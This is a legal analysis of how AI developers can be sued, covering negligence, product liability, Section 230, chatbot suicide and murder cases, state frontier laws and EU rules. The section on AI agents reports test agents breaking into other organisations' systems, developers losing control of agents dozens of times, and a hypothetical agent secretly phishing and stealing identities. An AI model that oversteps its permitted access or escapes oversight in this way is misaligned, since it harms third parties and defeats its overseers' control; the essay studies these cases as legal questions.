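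Some relationships create a wider duty. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient threatens to kill someone may have to protect the intended victim. A judge might hesitate to impose the same duty on a chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users. But the plaintiff in Florida also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. If that is true, OpenAI's own product contributed to the harm, and the case is about more than a failure to warn.

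The judge and the jury both consider foreseeability, but the judge considers it more generally. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), a lorry driver had stopped beside a California freeway for a snack, and a motorist hit the parked lorry and died. The state's Supreme Court explained that a judge deciding on duty asks only whether this general kind of conduct can foreseeably cause this general kind of harm. The jury considers what the driver should have expected at that spot. In a suit against an AI developer over a computer worm, the judge would ask whether weak safeguards can foreseeably lead to cyberattacks, and the jury would ask whether the developer should have expected something like that worm.

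### Causation

Jurors have to decide whether the loss would have happened without the developer's carelessness. The developer could hire an expert to try the criminal's prompts on three rival models. If two of those models wrote a working worm, the jurors might conclude that better safeguards would only have sent the criminal to a competitor. The trucking company would look for evidence that he had already tried those competitors and given up.

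Two juries could read the same chatbot conversations and reach different verdicts without contradicting each other, if each is deciding what caused a different person's death. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusion that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the federal suit because of the state one. The judge refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, partly because whether the chatbot caused her death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused his.

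### Losses that are only financial

Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. Someone who loses only money because an accident damaged somebody else's property usually can't recover it. In 2015 a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove about 15,000 people from their homes for months, and local shops lost their customers. The Supreme Court of California held in 2019 that the shops couldn't sue the gas company for the lost income. The court worried that liability would have no clear limit, since the shops' suppliers, and those suppliers' own suppliers, could also claim lost income.

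The trucking company's claim may depend on whether computer records are property. Suppose it spent $5 million rebuilding the records and lost $25 million of business in the meantime. It can probably claim the full $30 million if the worm damaged its property, but it may get nothing otherwise. Courts have disagreed about this in insurance disputes. A federal judge in Arizona treated lost data as physical damage in 2000, but a federal appeals court held in 2003 that data isn't tangible property. Under either view, the company's customers would have a much weaker claim for their late deliveries.

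Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability seems unfair. So a worm that cost ten thousand companies money might produce less liability per victim than one that hit a single warehouse.

### How a judge can end the case early

A defendant normally starts by asking the judge to dismiss the suit. The judge then assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would entitle the plaintiff to a remedy. A refusal to dismiss is not a finding that a model was unsafe, because nobody has tested the evidence yet.

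The two sides then exchange documents and question witnesses. Before trial, the defendant can ask for summary judgment, which the judge grants if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff on the evidence. OpenAI won this way in one of the first American cases about a chatbot's output. The radio host Mark Walters had sued for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false statement that Walters had embezzled money. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the statement and Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless.

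Expert evidence may decide more AI cases than any rule about duty. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. Judges often ask whether the method has been tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, and what its error rate is. Few methods for evaluating frontier models have a known error rate. Testimony would be especially easy to attack if the expert had tested a model's current version to show what last year's version would have done.

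California has a similar rule. In 2012 its Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude an expert who thought a small dental-implant company could have made up to $1 billion in extra profits if a university had run a clinical trial properly. If the trucking company's only expert on safeguards is just as speculative, the judge will exclude the testimony, and there may be nothing left for a jury to decide.

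Excluding experts can also hurt the developer, which needs evidence to justify its design under California's risk-benefit test.

A judge can also leave a complicated technical dispute to a jury. In November 2025 a Los Angeles judge ruled that juries would decide whether Meta, ByteDance, Alphabet and Snap had designed their platforms to addict young people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025). The companies had disputed the science at length.

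### Is a model a product?

A victim can claim negligence whether or not a model counts as a product. Strict liability for a defective design applies only to products, which traditionally meant physical objects. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on software in 2024, and the most common answer seemed to be that software isn't a product unless it is part of a physical one.

It is hard to say whether a chatbot that calls a poisonous mushroom safe is a product, because it resembles both a book and software. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick and eat mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book weren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it distinguished navigation charts, which other courts had treated as products because people use them like a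 compass, and suggested that software might be a product too.

The leading decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Orlando, Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

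That distinction works well for a missing age check but is harder to apply to a complaint that a chatbot was too agreeable, because the agreeableness exists only in what the chatbot writes. OpenAI's lawyers would call the complaint an objection to ideas. The families' lawyers would say that OpenAI trained the model to behave this way in every conversation, which sounds more like design. The families seem to have the better argument, though Conway's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

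OpenAI argues in Florida that ChatGPT isn't a product, let alone a defective one (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Winning that argument wouldn't necessarily end the suits. In 2023 the judge in the Los Angeles social media cases rejected the product claims but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence, which was enough to get them to a jury.

Legislatures can settle whether software is a product more easily than courts can. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), England's Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI systems count as products however companies supply them, and that the law cover defects that arise from later updates.

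### Speech and Section 230

Developers have two further defences that don't depend on whether a model is safe. One is the First Amendment, which generally stops courts from awarding damages for protected speech. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's output was speech and that its users had a right to receive it. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She left the company free to raise the issue again with more evidence.

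If a court treated the output as speech, developers could still be liable, because the law already allows damages for some speech, including fraud and defamation. But a jury probably couldn't award damages just because a chatbot expressed a harmful idea. Instructions for suicide or for a computer worm would be difficult cases.

The other defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. It covers only information "provided by another information content provider", and anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information counts as a provider. A model writes its own answers, so the natural reading is that Section 230 doesn't protect its developer. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the law, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI, though courts give little weight to what legislators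 say decades later.

Ashley St. Clair's suit against xAI is a good test of both defences. She sued in New York in January 2026, alleging that users had got xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised fake images of her. xAI could argue that the content was the users' because they supplied the photographs and instructions, but they didn't make the images themselves. The first dispute was over where the case should be heard. xAI moved it to federal court and sued St. Clair in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to sue there.

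The two defences are hard to combine. A developer that claims a First Amendment right in its model's output is treating the output as its own, or at least as something it helped to create. That makes it harder to tell the same court that somebody else provided the information.

### Misuse by the user or a criminal

A deliberate act by someone else can break the chain of causation, but in most states only if the defendant couldn't have foreseen it. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies have publicly warned about serious misuse, which makes it hard for them to call that misuse unforeseeable. They also warn that foreseeability is a "nebulous and pliable concept", and that judges sometimes use the word to reject claims they dislike for other reasons.

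The best-known case about misuse by the victim himself is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued that August. Their claims include strict liability and negligence, for both defective design and failure to warn, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and pointed out that its terms of service prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). It also said that Adam had been having suicidal thoughts since he was 11, years before he used the chatbot.

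The argument about the terms of service is weaker than it looks, because a company that forbids a use has thought of it, which helps to prove that the misuse was foreseeable. In California, a manufacturer that relies on misuse to escape liability for a defect must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI's point about Adam's earlier history is more serious, because it bears on whether he would have died anyway.

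Misuse can also reduce an award without defeating the claim, as a case about Tesla's Autopilot shows. Autopilot is an AI driver-assistance system, not a frontier model. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal crash involving Autopilot, in which the driver had been reaching for his dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. The jurors put 67% of the blame on him and 33% on Tesla, so Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million. They also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

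### The state of the injury cases

| Case | What the plaintiff alleges | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | ChatGPT contributed to a 16-year-old's suicide | Filed August 2025; joined with similar suits for pretrial work in early 2026 |
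| St. Clair v. xAI | Grok made sexualised fake images | Filed January 2026, then moved to federal court |
| Soelberg estate v. OpenAI | ChatGPT fed delusions that led to a murder and suicide | Judge let the suit continue alongside the state case in April 2026 |
| Florida State University suits | ChatGPT encouraged or assisted a mass shooting | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss in September and October 2026 |

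None of these steps established that a model was defective. *Garcia* settled before any jury could consider the evidence.

Raine's case is now part of a group called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which one California judge will manage. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases in the group, but National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the request to coordinate them discussed eight cases, five of which involved deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

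The judge can settle shared legal questions once, including whether ChatGPT is a product, and the families can use the same internal documents. Causation will still differ from one person to the next. The court will probably try a few cases next and use the verdicts to estimate what the others are worth, as courts often do with large groups of injury suits.

### AI agents that break into other companies

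In several incidents in 2026, AI agents that developers were testing got into other organisations' computer systems. No criminal misused these models, so the developer can't blame a third party. But a company whose systems the agents entered may find it hard to recover its costs.

Duty and causation look fairly easy to prove, because the developer was running the agents itself and logs should show what they did. The dispute would mainly be about breach of duty. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleges that OpenAI switched off filters that restrict harmful cyber activity and then didn't supervise the agents carefully, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. A jury could well find that careless. Developers can have good reasons to test a model without its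 filters, but doing so makes it more important to watch the model and isolate it from the internet.

OpenAI has said that every major AI lab has identified the same problem (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). In a negligence suit, this argument from industry practice might persuade some jurors that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors, but it would also help show that the danger was foreseeable.

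The victim's greater difficulty is the kind of loss it suffered. It may have paid engineers to work through the weekend, replaced its passwords and lost a few nervous customers. If the agents didn't damage any property, a judge may treat all of this as purely financial loss and end the negligence claim.

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers many of these costs. To sue over unauthorised access, a victim must usually have lost at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating the breach and restoring data. But the access must be intentional. A developer that tells its agents to attack a test server doesn't obviously intend them to enter someone else's. The victim could argue that the developer intended a break-in and was only wrong about the target, but courts tend to read criminal statutes like this one narrowly. The Act also rules out suits for the "negligent design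 or manufacture" of software.

The victim would therefore find negligence easier to prove than intent, but a negligence claim may not cover the loss. The hacking statute does cover it but requires intent. The case for intent would be much stronger if the developer's staff had noticed the agents inside another company's network and let them continue.

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST relies on this section in its suit against OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But the section doesn't create liability, and it lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability. It probably doesn't remove the need to prove state of mind either, because a company that says "we didn't know"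 is denying part of the plaintiff's case, not blaming the AI. California's hacking law covers someone who "knowingly" gets into a computer without permission, so LASST still has to show what OpenAI knew.

A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design would go further. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. The bill would make the developer liable if the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Jurors could presume that the agent acted with intent if they would infer intent from the same behaviour in a human. A victim of an intrusion by an agent would then have a claim without proving what any employee had in mind.

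#### The suits over the Hugging Face breach

LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 over the Hugging Face hack, though Hugging Face isn't part of the suit. LASST argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Because LASST doesn't own the hacked computers, it is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and says it had to spend its own staff time and money on the incident. In 2023, the Supreme Court of California accepted a similar basis for suing from a doctors' association that had diverted staff to oppose an insurer's policy. OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit".

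California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. He alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. He accuses the company of making AI agents without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). In a statement reported by CBS News, he called the attack "the predictable result" of a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI had reportedly told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

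Neither suit seeks ordinary damages, so a judge will probably decide both without a jury. The penalties may not matter much. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, OpenAI's two named entities would owe $400,000 between them. The court could find more violations, for example by counting each agent separately, but an injunction that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably cost it far more.

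Florida's attorney general has asked for a particularly broad injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. A judge who granted it would in effect create a licensing system for one company, with no statute defining who approves the guardrails or what they must do.

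### Abnormally dangerous activities

A few activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for the harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. A judge decides whether an activity qualifies. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the activity must be uncommon and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful.

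Only a few companies train frontier models, so the second condition looks easy to meet. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought frontier development could conceivably qualify, especially if models become able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. But they noted courts are reluctant to extend the list and usually don't apply the rule to a dangerous object after its maker has sold it. The argument is therefore stronger for a model that escapes from an internal test than for one that a customer misuses.

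In a 1990 case about a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, the appeals judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability. He reasoned that tank cars don't leak if people maintain them properly, so negligence law was enough. An AI developer would make the same argument about test environments, and would have to explain which precautions make them safe. If it hadn't taken those precautions before the accident, its explanation would help the plaintiff prove negligence.

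The developer's other option is to argue that nobody knows how to make such tests reliably safe. That argument would help the developer against a negligence claim, but it's almost exactly what a plaintiff needs to show for strict liability.

Weil favours strict liability because it makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including ones no court would think of. He considers this most important for harm to people who never chose to use the model, such as the trucking company, because customers who dislike a model's risks can switch to a competitor.

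### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Strict liability still can't make a company pay for a disaster that would bankrupt it. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in cases over smaller accidents.

Suppose a test has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Ordinary damages make the developer expect to pay $5 million for the accident. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion, and the developer could never pay most of it. To make the developer take that cost into account, a court would have to add

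$1 billion ÷ 10% = $10 billion

in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident occurred. Weil would award these damages without proof of malice or recklessness, which most states now require, and would make developers carry insurance. The award would be larger where the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

The economic reasoning is sound, but jurors would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If they put the chance of the catastrophe at 0.01%, the award would be $1 billion, and at 1% it would be $100 billion. Estimates from experts on AI risk differ by more than that factor of 100. A judge applying Rule 702 strictly might not let any of these experts give the jury an estimate.

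The Constitution is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and Weil's formula gives 200 times in this example. The Court has allowed higher ratios, and in 1993 it upheld a $10 million award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in 2007 it held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who aren't part of the suit, and that would include nearly everyone at risk from a catastrophe. Weil's damages are meant to deter, not punish, so a statute that said so clearly might survive, though relying on the present Court to uphold it would be risky.

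The proposal also depends on a warning, so it would do nothing about a model that behaves well until it causes a catastrophe. And if one small accident could cost a developer $10 billion, the developer would have a strong reason to hide it. Much of what the public knows about the 2026 intrusions came from the companies themselves, and they might have disclosed less under such a rule.

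## Suing over a broken safety rule

In a negligence suit, the victim normally has to persuade the jury that a careful developer would have behaved differently. Sometimes it's easier to show that the developer broke a safety statute.

The victim is best off if the statute contains a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue directly over the breach. Otherwise the victim can sue for ordinary negligence and rely on negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety statute can itself establish a failure to take reasonable care. If that rule doesn't apply, the breach may still be evidence of carelessness, and the jurors decide how much weight to give it.

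In 1920, New York's highest court ruled in a case about a man who was driving a buggy at night without lights and died in a collision with a car. The trial judge had let the jurors decide whether driving without lights was careless. The higher court held that this was a mistake. A statute required the lights, so leaving them off without an excuse was negligence, and the jurors had no power to relax the rule. They still had to decide whether the missing lights had caused the collision.

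### Who can enforce the state frontier laws

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois all penalise large developers for failing to publish or file a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a serious incident, or failing to follow their own safety plan. Illinois also penalises them for failing to hire an auditor.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. California limits them to $1 million per violation (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2026). Even the smallest company that has to write a plan earns that much in under 18 hours. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. In New York and Illinois the limit rises to $3 million for later violations. Victims don't get any of this money. In Illinois, for example,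 it goes into a fund named after the attorney general.

New York and Illinois also explicitly rule out a private right of action. New York's clause, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), prevents anyone from reading the Act to "establish, authorize or create" one. California's clause only reserves the penalty for the Attorney General, but California courts don't infer a private right of action unless the legislature clearly intended one. For this reason, the state's Supreme Court refused in 2010 to let a casino dealer sue under a statute about tips. A suit directly under SB 53 would almost certainly fail too.

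### Whether the exclusion blocks negligence per se

A victim who relies on negligence per se is suing for negligence, a claim that existed long before these statutes. The statute only changes how the victim proves that the developer was careless. So a statute that rules out a private right of action is naturally read as still allowing negligence per se.

Other clauses support this reading. Under Illinois's SB 315, the Act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". New York's Act lets a developer argue that somebody else is responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk, which suggests that the drafters expected people to sue over such harm. California's legislature has written a broader exclusion before. Its consumer privacy law prevents people from using its rules as the basis for a private suit "under any other law", and SB 53's penalty clause has nothing similar.

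Not all judges agree. In suits over stolen personal data, victims have often relied on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which only the government can enforce. A federal judge in Georgia accepted this argument in the Equifax breach suits in 2019. A federal judge applying New York law rejected it in 2021 because the Act doesn't give private parties a right to sue. A developer would argue in a New York court that the legislature deliberately gave enforcement to one official, and that allowing negligence per se would let anyone enforce the law.

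Even if the exclusion doesn't matter, the three states treat a broken statute differently.

| | What a breach does in a negligence suit |
| --- | --- |
| California | The court presumes carelessness, and the developer must prove an excuse |
| New York | The breach is negligence in itself, unless the developer has an excuse |
| Illinois | The breach is evidence of carelessness, which the developer can answer by showing that it acted reasonably |

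California's presumption shifts the burden of proof, so it would help a victim much more than the presumption in SB 813 would have helped a developer.

### Employees who report a breach

Employees are the only private people these laws clearly allow to sue, and only if the developer silences them or punishes them for reporting a problem. SB 53 lets them sue and recover their legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) adds that they can get only an injunction and those fees, not damages. An employee who reported that the company was breaking the law could probably claim damages under California's general whistleblower law, but one who reported a danger that broke no law might get only the injunction and fees.

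Illinois protects staff responsible for dealing with serious incidents when they report a violation, or a danger from a catastrophic risk, to officials or certain colleagues. SB 315 also amends the state's Whistleblower Act, which covers employees generally and lets them sue to get their jobs back and recover lost pay. The amendment protects an employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith. It doesn't specify who has to receive the disclosure, so it may cover an employee who goes to a journalist.

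The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has no section on whistleblowers, judging by its list of contents, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general law.

None of these suits would decide whether a model is safe. In Illinois, a member of the incident staff needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that there was a danger or a violation, so she could win even if the model turned out to be harmless. But her report might contain the evidence a victim needs.

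### A skipped test

Suppose the developer in the trucking company's case promised in its published plan that outside experts would spend 40 hours attacking each new model's cyber safeguards before release. The launch is running late, so the developer skips the test. Four months later the criminal's worm wipes the company's records, and the company sues under California law.

The company can easily prove that the developer broke SB 53, because the statute requires a large developer to follow its plan. The developer would answer that negligence per se is for standards that a public body sets, and that it wrote the 40-hour rule itself. In California, even a government agency's staff manual doesn't count unless the government has formally adopted it as law. The company would reply that it is relying on the statute, which makes the plan binding. Courts could easily disagree about this.

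The judge would then have to decide whether the legislature meant to protect people like the victim. The findings at the start of the statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), help both sides. The legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency, so the developer could argue that the law protects the public's access to information. But the same sentence adds that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The victim has the better argument, because a statute can protect the whole public, as traffic laws do, and a law concerned only with transparency wouldn't need to make developers keep their promises.

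The plaintiff will have more trouble showing that it suffered the kind of harm the statute aims to prevent. In an English case from 1874, a storm washed sheep off a ship that didn't have the pens an animal-disease law required. Pens would have kept the sheep on board, but the owner lost the case because the law was meant to stop disease from spreading.

SB 53's safety plans address catastrophic risk, and a $30 million loss is far below the statute's $1 billion threshold. The company could reply that the size of the loss doesn't change the kind of danger, just as a fire code passed after hundreds of people died in a theatre also applies to a fire that kills one person. This argument is reasonable if the skipped test was meant to find out whether the model could cause a catastrophe. But the threshold is part of the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, and a judge might not be willing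 to ignore it.

The list of causes is a bigger obstacle. Under California's and Illinois's laws, helping someone make a weapon counts only if the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Here a criminal told the model to write a worm and then released it himself, so his attack probably isn't on the list, even if it had done $2 billion of damage. A company hacked by an escaped AI agent would be in a stronger position than the trucking company. Unlike the two state laws, the FRONTIER Act includes help with cyber weapons in its list.

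If the judge accepts all this, the jury still has to decide whether the skipped test made a difference. Suppose jurors think there is a 70% chance that the testers would have found the weakness, and a 70% chance that the developer would then have fixed it in time. The chance of both is 49%, so the company suing loses. It would also lose if the plan had promised only an hour of testing and the weakness took seven hours to find. California's presumption applies only to death, injury or damage to property, so the company again has to show that its records are property.

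A developer that skipped the test because it had found a better one might not be found negligent. In California, it can rebut the presumption of negligence by proving that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done. Being late for a launch wouldn't excuse skipping the test.

The company probably can't use negligence per se on these facts, but it can still show the jury the plan. Courts generally let jurors hear that a company broke its own safety rules, while telling them that those rules don't settle what reasonable care requires. This may also be the best result for safety. If breaking a plan automatically proved negligence, a developer that promised 40 hours and did 30 would be worse off than one that promised an hour and did it, so developers would learn to promise less. Under ordinary negligence law, the jury can decide that an hour was too little even if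 the developer promised no more.

### Bills that would let victims sue

Four proposals in Congress would give victims a right to sue that doesn't depend on any of this.

| Proposal | Who could sue | What they would have to prove | What they could get | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, groups of individuals, and state and federal attorneys general | Careless design or warnings, a broken warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Damages, an injunction and legal fees | Introduced September 2025 |
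| Senator Blackburn's draft | People harmed by an AI system | Negligence, a defect or a broken warranty | Compensation, including for financial and psychological harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Presumably victims of hacking | Unclear | Presumably damages | Proposed by November 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Third parties harmed by AI agents | Unclear | Damages | Draft, October 2026 |

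Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. That would end the argument over whether ChatGPT is one. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* counts financial injury as harm, so victims wouldn't have to show that lost data is property. They could recover damages for defects that appear when somebody misuses the product in a foreseeable way, even if the developer had taken "all possible care".

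A victim who blames a careless design would normally have to prove that there was a reasonable alternative design, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill doesn't clearly require this proof for the strict liability claim, so most victims would probably bring both claims.

The bill also has its own version of negligence per se. If a product doesn't comply with a safety statute, the court must treat it as defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce. A product that complies can still be defective. In the skipped-test case, the developer would argue that it, not its product, broke SB 53. But the bill defines a product's "design" to include "training, testing, auditing, and fine-tuning" it, so a court could treat a missing test as a flaw in the product. The trucking company would still have to show that SB 53 was meant to reduce this risk.

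A business might not be able to sue. The bill defines claimants to include corporations, and its heading for developers' duties refers to harm to a "business or consumer". But the clause that creates the right to sue gives it to attorneys general, "an individual" and "a class of individuals". The Supreme Court held in 2012 that "individual" in a federal statute ordinarily means a human being. This looks like a drafting mistake, and changing one word would fix it.

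The bill would make developers' terms of service unenforceable where they waive a user's rights or unreasonably limit liability. This ban seems to cover terms like the one xAI cited when it sued Ashley St. Clair in Texas. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before Congress passed it, as long as the victim sued afterwards. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* warns that this raises questions of fairness and due process. States could still give victims stronger protection.

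In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft of the Trump America AI Act, which runs to nearly 300 pages. Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, describes liability rules that closely resemble the AI LEAD Act's, including the exception for manifestly unreasonable designs. The draft would also create a duty of care for chatbots and treat breaches as unfair or deceptive practices under federal law. It would repeal Section 230 after two years and override some state AI laws, though Stone expects many state laws to survive. Blackburn hadn't formally introduced the bill by late March.

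The two remaining proposals are about AI agents. At the end of September, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Crowell & Moring describe both bills in one sentence, as making the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking, but do not say how much fault a victim would have to prove.

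How useful these bills are will depend largely on the fault standard. Suppose a developer's test agents break into a company's network, and the company spends $2 million investigating and cleaning up. Hacking law already covers that cost but requires intent. A bill that also required intent would add very little. If the company had to prove only carelessness, and could recover financial losses, the bill would fill the largest gap in current law. Under strict liability, the company would win even if the developer had supervised the agents well.

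### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has already passed a law of this kind, the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. The victim has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, not that the developer was careless. A major update can count as a new product, so a model on sale before December may come under the new rules later. The developer is also responsible for defects that arise because it didn't supply a necessary safety update.

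The directive helps victims get evidence, which matters more in Europe because many courts there give the parties little access to each other's files. A victim who presents enough to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results and records of what the developer knew. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

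The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to protect against the harm the victim suffered. This is very close to negligence per se, which also requires that the rule was meant to prevent that kind of harm. If there is a defect and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If the technology's complexity makes a defect or its role in the harm excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes it once the victim shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

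A European victim of the skipped test would have to show that the developer broke a mandatory rule. Breaking a promise under the Code of Practice isn't enough, because the Code is voluntary. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce systemic risks. If a court treated that as a product safety requirement, the skipped test might raise the presumption. The developer would reply that the duty concerns very large-scale harm, so the victim would face much the same problem as under SB 53.

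The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so parents could use it to sue over a child's suicide. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and loss of data, except data used for work. If a worm destroys a photographer's laptop, which holds client files and family pictures, she can claim for the laptop and probably the pictures, but not the client files. Only human beings can claim, so a European trucking company would get nothing, and its records would be excluded as business data in any case. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss either.

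A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped businesses in suits based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a breach of duty had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

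EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. A victim in a country that misses the deadline can't sue a developer under the directive itself, because directives don't impose duties on private companies until a member state writes them into national law. Courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they could, and the victim might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

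Businesses will have to rely on each country's own law of fault. In Germany, anyone who carelessly breaks a statute meant to protect other people must compensate them, and the compensation can cover purely financial losses. A German trucking company could argue that the developer broke the AI Act by skipping the test, but it would have to persuade a judge that the EU wrote the Act's rules on systemic risk to protect individual businesses from losses like this one.

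## Suing over what a developer said about safety

Suppose the developer that skipped its 40-hour test also reported at launch that outside experts had run it. Anyone who sues over that report can avoid most of the argument about what a careful developer would have done. The jury has to decide whether the report was false, which the developer's own records will probably show, but not whether the model is safe.

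Victims usually have trouble proving reliance. The trucking company never read the report, so it couldn't sue for fraud. A hospital that chose the model because of the report has a much stronger case. If it paid $3 million for a model that was worth only $2 million without the test, it has lost $1 million even if nobody ever attacks the model.

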